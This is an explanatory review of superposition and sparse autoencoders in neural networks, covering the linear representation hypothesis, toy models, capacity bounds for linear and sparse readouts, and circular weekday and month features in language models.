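# Superposition in neural networks: do features add linearly, and what do non-linear dictionaries such as KAN-SAE change?

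## Features, sparse autoencoders and the meanings of "linear"

Superposition means that a layer of a neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. It matters mostly to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network by breaking its computation into parts that a person can understand. Researchers usually can't do this neuron by neuron, because neurons mostly don't represent exactly one property each. The field's most common tool, the sparse autoencoder, rests on the assumption that the numbers inside a layer are a sum of separate contributions, one for each property present. Researchers disagree about how far that holds, partly because different papers use the word "linear" to mean different things.

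### Activations, features and neurons

For each piece of input, such as a word of text or a patch of a weather map, a network layer produces a vector of numbers called an activation. Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, studied a weather-forecasting model whose activation for each patch has 384 numbers. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being about dogs or a patch of atmosphere lying inside a typhoon. Each feature has a value for each input, which may be yes or no or a matter of degree. It is hard to define a feature more precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions, leaned towards one and warned against settling on any too early.

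A single neuron, meaning one entry of the activation, is often a poor unit for explaining a network because it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called "polysemantic". One proposed explanation is that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which may involve many neurons, and that the feature's value sets how far the activation moves along that direction.

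Take a layer with only two neurons. Let the feature "cat" have the direction (1, 0) and the feature "happy" the direction (0.6, 0.8), both of length one. For a text in which "cat" has the value 2 and "happy" the value 1, the activation is

```
2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)
```

The first neuron responds to both features, so its value of 2.6 does not determine either one. Taking the inner product of the activation with the cat direction (multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products) also gives 2.6, of which 0.6 is interference from "happy". The vector (1, −0.75) removes this interference because it is at right angles to the happy direction, and its inner product with the activation is exactly 2, the value of "cat". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a pair of features with the same names to make the point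 that the vector that carries a feature can differ from the vector that reads it out. A linear readout recovers a feature's value as a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant.

### Superposition, and what only looks like it

This method fails with a third feature. Suppose that "question", for texts that contain a question, has the direction (−0.8, 0.6). A vector for reading "cat" without interference would now have to be at right angles to both "happy" and "question", and in a plane only the zero vector is. In this situation, called superposition, the layer has more features than dimensions, so their directions have to overlap and no weighted sum gives the right answer for every combination of values. Superposition can still be useful if most features are absent from most inputs, because absent features don't interfere. Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce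 it in small artificial networks.

A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives a simple counterexample. If two features lie along the two neuron axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45°, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes each neuron respond to both, but only because the features no longer line up with the axes. The directions are still at right angles, so a readout along one picks up nothing from the other, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement with no loss.

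Bricken and colleagues found another reason neurons can become polysemantic. In their example, a single on-off neuron has to help predict which of four equally likely, mutually exclusive features is present. If it fires for one of the four, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss drops to about 0.7, so training pushes the neuron toward firing for two.

For reasons like the rotation example, Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of feature directions, without reference to neurons. They take their definition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026). A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's and some procedure can recover every feature's value from the activation to within a stated tolerance. The measure of recovery is R², which equals 1 for perfect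 recovery and 0 for a procedure that always outputs the feature's average.

### The standard sparse autoencoder

In the example above the directions were given. In a trained network nobody knows them in advance, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way to estimate them. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a long list of coefficients, few of which are active at once. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with lists of between 512 and 131,072 coefficients. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the same method to language models at about the same time. The standard version looks like this:

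```
u = E(x − c) + b              weighted inputs
z = ReLU(u)                   coefficients
x̂ = Dz + c                    reconstruction
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁
```

Here x is the activation. The constant vector c is subtracted at the start and added back at the end. The matrix E has one row of weights for each coefficient. Multiplying by E and adding the constant vector b gives the weighted inputs u. ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so a coefficient is active only if its weighted input is above zero. The first two lines form the encoder.

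The third line is the decoder. The columns of D form the dictionary, and each column is a candidate feature direction. The SAE reconstructs the activation as x̂, the sum of these columns weighted by the entries of z.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the loss small. The loss has two terms. The first is the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ leaves fewer coefficients active but makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers usually fix the columns of D at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the columns.

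The two-neuron layer can illustrate the whole computation. Let the columns of D be the directions of "cat", "happy" and "question", let the rows of E be (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (−0.8, 0.6), and set b and c to zero. The activation (2.6, 0.8) then gives the weighted inputs 2, 1 and −1.6. The last number is pure interference, because the text contains no question, and the gate sets it to zero. The coefficients are therefore 2, 1 and 0, the reconstruction is exact, and the loss is 3λ.

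The readout can also be wrong. If only "question" is present, with the value 1, the activation is (−0.8, 0.6) and the coefficient for "happy" comes out at 0.75, although it should be 0. A constant of −0.75 in b would remove this error, but then a true value of 1 for "happy" would read as 0.25. Shi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms, saying that a non-linear readout can suppress small interference but shrinks the true values as well.

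### Latents and how researchers judge them

The coefficients in z are called latents. Shi and colleagues avoid calling them features because researchers are trying to find out whether a latent matches a feature of the network. They repeat a caution from the Gemma Scope team, which released a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, that a dictionary with 30 million latents would not establish that a model has 30 million features.

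Latents that never or almost never activate are called dead latents. ReLU is flat below zero, so a latent whose weighted input is negative for every activation gets no gradient from the loss and tends to stay dead. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match activations that the SAE reconstructed poorly. The survey reports measurements by Gao and colleagues in which up to 90% of latents died in very wide dictionaries without countermeasures, while a better training recipe kept the figure to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents. A low share of dead latents means that the SAE uses most of its dictionary, but not that the latents in use correspond to anything in the network.

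Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces. It equals one minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance of the activations from their average. An SAE can score well on this measure by reconstructing variation that has little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues cite a case from Braun and colleagues in which 593 of an SAE's latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Replacing the activations' component along that direction at every token after the first barely changed the model's output.

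Steering is a more direct test. The researcher adds a vector, usually a multiple of a dictionary column, to the activation while the model runs and observes how the output changes. If activations are sums of scaled directions, adding a feature's direction raises that feature's value and leaves the others unchanged, so the result has a clear interpretation. Steering can also show whether later parts of the network use a property, whereas a readout only shows that the property can be recovered from the activation.

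### Four places where non-linearity can enter

Two of the four places are in the network under study, and two are in the SAE.

The network may mix features non-linearly. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that activations are approximately sums of feature directions scaled by the features' values:

```
x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …
```

where each f is a feature's value and each w its direction. No term depends on two features jointly. A network that also added f₁f₂v, an extra vector v that appears only when "cat" and "happy" occur together, would violate this. The hypothesis puts no such restriction on how the network computes the features in the first place. Elhage and colleagues think features are almost certainly non-linear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activation is linear.

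They also note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature. If "happy cat" is treated as a feature of its own, with value f₁f₂ and direction v, the interaction term becomes one more item in an ordinary sum. The claim that features interact is therefore always relative to some list of features, and anyone testing it has to specify that list.

Later layers may read features out non-linearly. Elhage and colleagues argued that a linear representation makes a feature easy for the next layer to pick up, since a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. Garg and colleagues split the idea of linear representation into two claims: that activations are sums of features, and that weighted sums of activations recover those features. They prove that a layer needs more dimensions if every feature must be recoverable linearly than if non-linear recovery is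 allowed.

An ordinary SAE is also non-linear at its gate, the function that turns weighted inputs into latent activations. ReLU, for example, turns weighted inputs of 2 and −2 into 2 and 0, which add up to 2, but it turns their sum, 0, into 0. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes several popular SAEs as a linear map, a non-linear function and a linear decoder, with the non-linear function as the main architectural difference. JumpReLU lets a weighted input through only above a learned threshold. TopK keeps the largest few and sets the rest to zero, so it compares latents with one another and is a gate only in a loose sense. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, each latent still has a flat boundary in activation space, and is active on one side and inactive on the other. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that such SAEs assume a flat surface can separate each concept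 from the rest.

Cheon's KAN-SAE replaces ReLU with a separately learned curve for each latent. Cheon calls the ReLU baseline a "linear SAE", which is easy to misread because ReLU is also non-linear.

Finally, the standard SAE decoder is linear in z. The reconstruction is a sum of dictionary vectors scaled by their coefficients, whatever gate produced those coefficients. The decoder is where the assumption that features add enters the SAE, and KAN-SAE keeps it linear. *PolySAE* (2026) instead adds terms to the decoder for latents that are active together.

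### Two meanings of "linear superposition"

Cheon uses "linear superposition" to mean that the activation is a sum of scaled directions. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) uses the phrase the same way for text embeddings. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies the same idea to the GraphCast weather model, rebuilding its activations as sparse linear combinations of dictionary vectors.

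Prieto and colleagues mean something else. In their definitions a feature is in linear superposition if a linear readout recovers it to the stated tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear readout does. The activation is a plain sum in both cases. (Their word for the readout is "decoder", which adds to the confusion, since in an SAE it is the encoder that recovers values from the activation.)

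An example from Shi and colleagues shows how a representation can be linear in one sense but not the other. It stores two yes-or-no features in a single number by giving them the directions +1 and −1, so the activation is f₁ − f₂. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. A non-linear readout takes ReLU of the activation for the first feature and ReLU of its negative for the second. It is wrong only when both features are present and cancel out, so its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.99 if each feature is present in one input out of a hundred. The best linear readout has an R² of ½, however rare the features are. This is non-linear superposition by the definitions of Prieto and colleagues, for any tolerance tight enough to rule out the linear readout, but it is linear in Cheon's sense because the activation is exactly a sum of two scaled directions.

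Below, "additive mixing" refers to the first meaning, that an activation is a sum of separate contributions, one from each active feature. "Linear readout" refers to the second, that a weighted sum of the activation's entries, plus a constant, recovers a feature's value.

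## The view that features are directions that add

Most of the theory in favour of additive mixing shows that a layer can store many more features than it has dimensions by summing overlapping directions, as long as few features are active at once. This addresses the concern that overlapping directions would interfere too much for a network to store features this way. The theory doesn't establish whether trained networks actually add their features, and the evidence on that question is less direct.

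### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues built about the smallest network in which the problem arises. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so they invented the data. Each input is a list f of feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability, which they call the sparsity, and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The network compresses the list into an activation with fewer entries and then tries to rebuild it:

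```
x = Wf                        activation
f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)             rebuilt feature values
loss = Σ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²        summed over features and inputs
```

The columns of W are the feature directions, so the first line is exactly additive mixing. The second line takes the inner product of the activation with each feature's own direction, adds a constant and applies ReLU. In the loss, Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which Elhage and colleagues set in advance so that errors on some features count more than errors on others. Training adjusts W and b. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained the same network without the ReLU.

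"Toy Models of Superposition" describes an experiment with five features and two dimensions. If the features are dense, meaning that they are nonzero on most inputs, the network gives the two most important features directions at right angles and drops the other three. As the features become sparser, the network keeps more of them by letting their directions overlap. In a larger version with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features start to overlap first, and the most important ones overlap only at higher sparsity. As sparsity increases, the network first arranges features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and then in other shapes. A network without the ReLU keeps only as many features as it has dimensions, whatever the sparsity.

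One of the observed shapes is a pentagon, which fits five features into two dimensions with 72° between neighbours. Reading a feature along its own direction also picks up 0.31 times the value of each neighbour and −0.81 times the value of each of the other two features. If only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative interference from the other readings. Adding a constant of −0.31 before the ReLU removes the positive interference too, but a true value of 1 then reads as 0.69.

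Scherlis and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, made the role of sparsity precise in a related model. Their features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the best way to allocate dimensions depends on the average fourth power of a feature's value. If this average is above 3, its value for a normal distribution, features of middling importance each get a fraction of a dimension, whereas if it is below 3, every feature gets a whole dimension or none. Sparse features have a high average fourth power because a rarely active feature must take large values when it is active to have a variance of 1.

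### Two features in one dimension, three in two

Two cases from the survey by Shi and colleagues are small enough to work out by hand. One is the earlier example in which a single number, x = f₁ − f₂, stores two yes-or-no features as +1 and −1, each present with probability p. The ReLU readout is wrong only when both are present. That happens with probability p², so the average squared error for each feature is p². The variance of a yes-or-no feature is p(1 − p), which gives

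```
R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)
```

This approaches 1 as the features become rarer. A linear readout stays at ½ because f₁ and f₂ each contribute half of the variance of x, and making both features rarer shrinks their contributions equally.

The same example shows why superposition reduces error when features are sparse. Storing only f₁ and always reading f₂ as absent would give a total error of p, because f₂ is missed every time it appears. Storing both gives only 2p², since sharing a dimension causes errors only when both features appear together. If each feature is present in one input out of a hundred, storing both reduces the total error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

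A linear readout can't achieve this gain. For n independent features of equal variance in d dimensions, every linear readout loses at least as much variance as dropping n − d features would, however the directions are arranged. In the example, two features in one dimension together lose one feature's worth of variance, which accounts for the ½ each. This limit also explains why the toy network without a ReLU keeps only the most important features.

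The other case has three features in a plane, with directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Every pair has an inner product of −½, and no feature's value is ever negative. If only the first feature is active, with value t, the inner products of the activation with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU turns these into t, 0 and 0, so recovery is exact for any t. When all three features are active with the same value, their directions sum to zero. The activation is then (0, 0), the same as for an input with no active features, so no readout, however complicated, can tell the two inputs apart.

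If the first two features both have the value 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), the inner products are ½, ½ and −1, and the ReLU readout gives ½ for each active feature instead of 1. But if at most two features are ever active, only one combination of values produces this activation, so a better readout could recover the correct values. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this using red, green and blue as the three features. A dark red and a salmon pink map to the same point in the plane, but the salmon pink contains all three colours, so a limit of two colours at a time rules it out.

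In both cases the activation is exactly a sum of scaled directions, but recovering the features takes a non-linear readout. A researcher who gets a poor score from a linear readout could therefore be wrong to conclude that the network doesn't represent the feature, or that it mixes features non-linearly.

### How many dimensions recovery takes

Garg and colleagues asked how this works out for large numbers of features. Suppose there are n features, of which at most k are nonzero on any input, with values between −1 and 1. They wanted to know how many dimensions a layer needs if a single linear map has to recover every feature, on every such input, to within a fixed tolerance ε. They compared the answer with older results from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements. Leaving out constants, the number of dimensions that suffices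 is

```
one linear map:          k² log n
sparse optimisation:     k log(n/k)
```

The k² comes from limiting the total interference. If any two directions overlap by less than ε/k, the k active features together cause less than ε of interference. Random directions meet this limit once the layer has on the order of (k/ε)² log n dimensions.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no arrangement does much better, even if each feature is read along a different vector from the one that carries it. In d dimensions, the table of inner products between all the reading vectors and all the carrying vectors has rank at most d. A known theorem implies that a low-rank table with entries near 1 on its diagonal must also have a large entry somewhere off the diagonal. They apply the theorem to every sufficiently large subset of the features, then use a counting argument to show that some reading vector responds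 noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so if those k features are active together, the interference exceeds the tolerance. The resulting lower bound on d is (k²/log k) log(n/k), which means that nearly k² dimensions are necessary.

Of all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation, sparse optimisation picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, such as random ones, this recovers every feature's value exactly.

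The two results are compatible because they concern different readouts of the same kind of activation. Both assume that the activation is an exact sum of feature directions, and both cover every possible pattern of k active features. A linear map applies the same weights to every input, while sparse optimisation solves a new problem for each input and so can adapt to the active features. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the number of dimensions a linear map needs, but only about doubles the number sparse optimisation needs. In both cases, the required number of dimensions grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so the total can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

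Garg and colleagues' result is also compatible with the example of +1 and −1, where a linear readout never exceeds an R² of ½, because the two use different measures of error. Garg and colleagues require each reading to be within a fixed tolerance, say 0.1. R² compares the squared error with the feature's variance, which is only about 0.01 for a feature present in one input out of a hundred. A reading that is always off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01 and therefore an R² of about 0, even though it easily separates presence from absence.

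The encoder of a standard SAE also has a ReLU, but in the worst case this adds almost nothing to what a linear readout can do. Garg and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no features. If the ReLU's output is positive exactly when the feature is present, then the weighted sum inside it is above some threshold exactly when the feature is present, and their bound covers linear readouts with thresholds.

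Features are much easier to read out from typical inputs than from the worst ones. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse when the toy model's own readout identifies exactly the right set of active features, again for yes-or-no features. If the directions are well spread and the active features are a random selection, the readout succeeds with high probability for up to about d/log n active features. If it has to succeed for every selection, the limit falls to about √d. This is because interference from a random selection has mixed signs and mostly cancels, while interference from the worst selection adds up. For 50 features in 25 dimensions, with directions spread as evenly as possible, their formula guarantees success for every selection of up to three active features, but they also show a selection of six that a readout of this form recovers.

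It follows that an SAE's encoder can misread some inputs even if the activation is a perfect sum and the dictionary is exactly right.

### When overlap helps

In the results so far, overlap between features is harmful. That fits the toy data, in which features are independent, but features in text aren't. For example, a passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas.

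Prieto and colleagues wanted data with realistic correlations and a known list of features. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words, and treated each word as one feature. They cut the text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of the words appear in each block, ignoring order and repetition (a "bag of words"). This gave them about 1.6 million training examples, each a list of 10,000 yes-or-no values. They then trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues to compress and rebuild these lists.

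Before the ReLU, the network's reading of a word is the word's own value times the squared length of its direction, plus a constant, plus the value of every other word times the overlap between the two words' directions. This last term would be noise if the words were independent, but if "December" tends to appear where "Christmas" does, an overlap between their directions makes "December" evidence for "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

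Overlap does no harm in the extreme case where the n features are so strongly correlated that their values vary along only d independent directions. A linear network with d dimensions can then rebuild all of them exactly by principal component analysis, which keeps the d directions along which the data vary most. The loss of n − d features' worth of variance doesn't apply here, because it assumed independent features. Real text only approximates this case, so the network still needs the ReLU and a negative constant to avoid detecting "Christmas" in every passage about December.

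The measurements fit this account. When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the network rebuilds it at 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the validation examples that contain the word, the surrounding words bring the value closer to 1. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members have an R² of almost zero in isolation but above 0.5 in real text.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, makes the network rely more on constructive interference. Filtering out interference with a ReLU takes a direction of about length one for each of the n stored features, so the sum of squared weights is about n. The solution that exploits correlations needs only about d, the number of dimensions. When Prieto and colleagues mapped the learned directions of a network with 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions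 and came back with weight decay. This result is relevant to language models, which are also trained with weight decay and whose SAE dictionaries also contain clusters of related directions. The view that networks spread directions as far apart as possible does not explain such clusters.

The months of the year show the same effect. January appears with February and December more often than with August, and so on around the year. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions of the twelve months lie in order on a circle when viewed along their two main axes. The months in this network are separate yes-or-no features with one direction each, and the activation is their sum by construction. A linear readout recovers them with an R² of 0.98. A circle is therefore not by itself evidence against additive mixing, although some researchers take circles of months or weekdays in language models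 as evidence that certain features need more than one direction.

Circles can also appear without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add whole numbers modulo 113 and another to give the compass direction between two of 1,000 cities in the United States, using data in which no two inputs were correlated. The first network's representations still contained a circle, and the second's contained a map. A linear readout predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions for these coordinates and replacing everything else with its average lowered the map network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those directions lowered it to 22%. A coordinate can still be one term in a sum, but Prieto and colleagues point out that such features fit awkwardly with one part of the usual idea of linearity, that a longer vector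 means a stronger feature. Doubling the length of a "dog" vector may mean that the text is more strongly about dogs, but doubling a cosine gives a different cosine or a number outside the range of cosines.

Constructive interference and filtering can also occur in the same network. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovers the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 words need a non-linear readout, if an R² of 0.5 counts as recovery. The network adds the directions of both groups in the same way.

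### What the toy models take for granted

These networks are weak evidence for additive mixing because the researchers built x = Wf into each of them. Training could change which directions the network used but not whether it added them. The theorems of Garg and colleagues and of Ivanitskiy and colleagues also assume that features add. All of this work therefore shows that additive superposition can occur, and under what conditions, but not that trained networks use it. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was very unclear what would generalise from their toy models to real networks. In 2026, Shi and colleagues still treat the linear format as a premise, because anyone applying the definition of superposition to a trained network must first assume some relation between properties of the input and activations, and the linear representation hypothesis is the usual choice.

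The objection is correct, but the toy models are still useful. Together with the capacity results, they show that a layer can store more features than it has dimensions as a sum of directions. Without them, a critic could argue that a language model can't be storing what it knows this way, because it knows far more things than any of its layers has dimensions.

Prieto and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to report at each point in a text which words had appeared so far. A transformer's layers are non-linear, so the sum was not built in. The word vectors it learned showed the same semantic clusters and circle of months as in the toy models. This makes it more plausible that the toy results carry over, but finding similar geometry doesn't test whether the activations are sums.

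Elhage and colleagues give a more general reason to expect features to add. They construct an example of how a network with several layers could store features non-linearly and retrieve them, but they suspect this would usually use the network inefficiently.

### Evidence from trained language models

Some evidence that features add is older than SAEs. In word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, subtracting the vector for "man" from that of "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Arora and colleagues found in 2018 that the vector of a word with several meanings is approximately a sum of vectors for those meanings, weighted by how often each meaning occurs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of "tie", whose vector combines one component close to words for clothing with another close to words for sports results. Arora and colleagues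 also proved that such sums should arise under a simplified model of how text is generated. This is fairly direct evidence of additive mixing, but it concerns single word vectors, not the activations inside a modern language model.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known large-scale result for activations in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic language model. They took the activations from the middle of the residual stream, the running vector to which each transformer layer adds its output. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance.

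Many latents had a recognisable meaning. One was active for both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. Others were active for the same idea in several languages, or for both code with a security flaw and discussions of security flaws. Finding so many meaningful directions is evidence that directions play some part in how the model represents things.

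How well the sum fits is weaker evidence. A dictionary with millions of entries can approximate many kinds of data, and the sum may still miss about a third of the variance. SAEs whose directions hardly move from their random starting points also score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Some latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, including 65% of those in the largest. Templeton and colleagues caution that their set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether it captures the model's computations faithfully.

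Steering also provides causal evidence. Templeton and colleagues changed the values of latents, including ones for deception, sycophancy and bias, and the model's output changed in ways that matched the latents' apparent meanings. Other researchers have steered models with directions they found without SAEs. So at least some features respond to addition. But steering usually moves one feature at a time, and features that respond individually could still interact when two are active together. Steering therefore provides little evidence that the f₁f₂ term is absent, as additive mixing requires.

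Newer evidence comes from how language models improve with size. If the directions in a layer of width d are roughly random, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/d. Liu and colleagues therefore argued in 2025 that if interference is a model's main source of error, its loss should fall in proportion to 1/d as its layers get wider. In openly available language models, they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted 1. Shi and colleagues are cautious about this result. The analysis treats each token in the vocabulary as a feature and looks only at the final matrix, which turns activations into predictions, so it does not measure the intermediate layers. A matching exponent also doesn't establish that interference is the mechanism.

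### What the next layer can read

The most general argument for additive mixing concerns the architecture of networks rather than any measurement. If the activation is a sum, then the input that a neuron in the next layer computes from it, using a vector of weights v, splits up in the same way:

```
v·x = f₁(v·w₁) + f₂(v·w₂) + f₃(v·w₃) + …
```

Each feature raises or lowers the neuron's input by an amount that depends on that feature alone, and training can set that amount by adjusting v. Elhage and colleagues point out that if a feature were stored non-linearly, the next layer could not pick it out in a single step. They regard linear representations as the network's natural format because most of its computation is multiplying vectors by matrices.

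This argument is plausible, but it supports linear readout more than additive mixing. Suppose the activation contains an interaction term f₁f₂u. In a layer with enough dimensions, a neuron can still read f₁ perfectly, using weights at right angles to u and to the directions of the other features. So interactions can be present even if the next layer can conveniently read each feature. Conversely, with the three features at 120°, the activation is a sum, but no single weighted sum recovers a feature on every input. Garg and colleagues leave open the question of when features can be linearly readable without being linearly represented.

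They also note that a layer with a few thousand neurons computes only a few thousand weighted sums, far fewer than the number of features the previous layer could hold. The next layer therefore can't simply extract each feature separately, so how well each one could be read on its own may matter less than the argument assumes.

None of this requires every feature to be a direction. According to Shi and colleagues, Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the weak claim that some concepts have linear representations from the strong claim that all of them do. The weak claim is enough to make superposition a meaningful idea for those concepts, and evidence from probes and steering supports it well. The strong claim has known counterexamples in some models. Language models also represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions, but nobody has established how common such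 cases are.

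## The view that features are more than single directions

An activation can be a sum of feature contributions even if some features do not always contribute a multiple of the same vector. A weekday feature, for example, might contribute one of seven vectors arranged in a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models contain features of this kind. They accept that activations are sums and dispute only that every feature's contributions lie along a single line.

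### A sum of vector-valued features

In their version of the sum, a feature's value can be a short list of numbers:

```
x ≈ V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …
```

Each f is now a list, and each V is a matrix with one column per entry in that list. If every list has one entry, this is the ordinary sum of scaled directions. Different features should occupy spaces nearly at right angles to each other, so that the features interfere little.

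If the days of the week are numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, day k can be given the value (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). Monday is then (1, 0), Tuesday is about (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday is about (−0.90, 0.43). The weekday's contribution to the activation is the first number times one fixed vector plus the second number times another. Someone could therefore describe the weekday as two ordinary features that happen to vary together.

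Engels and colleagues give a criterion for when a feature should count as multi-dimensional. A feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time. They suggest latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts, and dog breeds as an example of parts that are never active together. If neither kind of split exists, the feature is irreducible. A continuous circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other (if the first is 1, the second must be 0), so they are not independent, and both are nonzero almost everywhere under any rotation, so they are not mutually exclusive.

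Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so the researchers measure how close they come. The first measure is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates across all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second.

### Circles of weekdays and months

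To search for such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE dictionary vectors by how similar their directions were. They expected an SAE to use many similar vectors to represent one irreducible feature, so a group of similar vectors might span it. They reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and examined the shapes the points formed. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they found circles for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they found circles for days and months.

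They then looked for tasks in which a model might use these circles, and chose prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of the 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, although it has the circles too.

The main experiment moved the activation around the circle to change the day or month. At the token that names the day, the researchers fitted a plane in which the seven days lie on a circle. They moved the activation to the point for a different day and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. If the model reads the day from this plane, its answer should change to match the new day. In the early layers of both models, the edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that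 token.

The researchers measured the effect in logits, the scores from which a language model computes the probability of each next token. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer's logit was on average 2.58 higher than the original answer's, which makes the new answer about 13 times as likely as the original. The plane found by grouping SAE vectors gave a difference of 2.01. In layer 6, that plane gave a difference of 2.32, while the plane fitted directly to layer 8 had almost no effect.

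These interventions are good evidence that the two models read the day from a plane, but they don't show that the models calculate by moving around the circle. At least one model apparently calculates another way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model has the circle of months at the token "August", but it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only later turns 14 into February.

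The evidence comes from copying part of an activation from one prompt into another. When Feucht and colleagues copied the part that carries the answer from the August question into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to output 14, not 2 or "February". Across all the month questions, the model gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting outputs exactly 100 too large as correct. Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months produced "February".

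This weakens the claim by Engels and colleagues that the circles are the basic unit of computation in these tasks, although Feucht and colleagues tested a different model and caution against generalising from it. It doesn't weaken the case for multi-dimensional features, because Llama-3.1-8B still calculates with circles, though not with the circle of months. It represents the intermediate sum on several circles, including ones that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and moving the activation around these circles changes the answer.

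### Is the weekday ring continuous?

If the circle of weekdays is a continuous scale, the points between Monday and Tuesday should represent times such as Monday night. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in layer 30 of Mistral 7B, where the phrase "very early on" moved a weekday's activation towards the previous day and "very late on" moved it towards the next.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) provided further support in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers often call such a curve, or a curved surface, a "representation manifold". Steering along the curve shifted the model's output smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while steering in a straight line between two distant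 days made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours.

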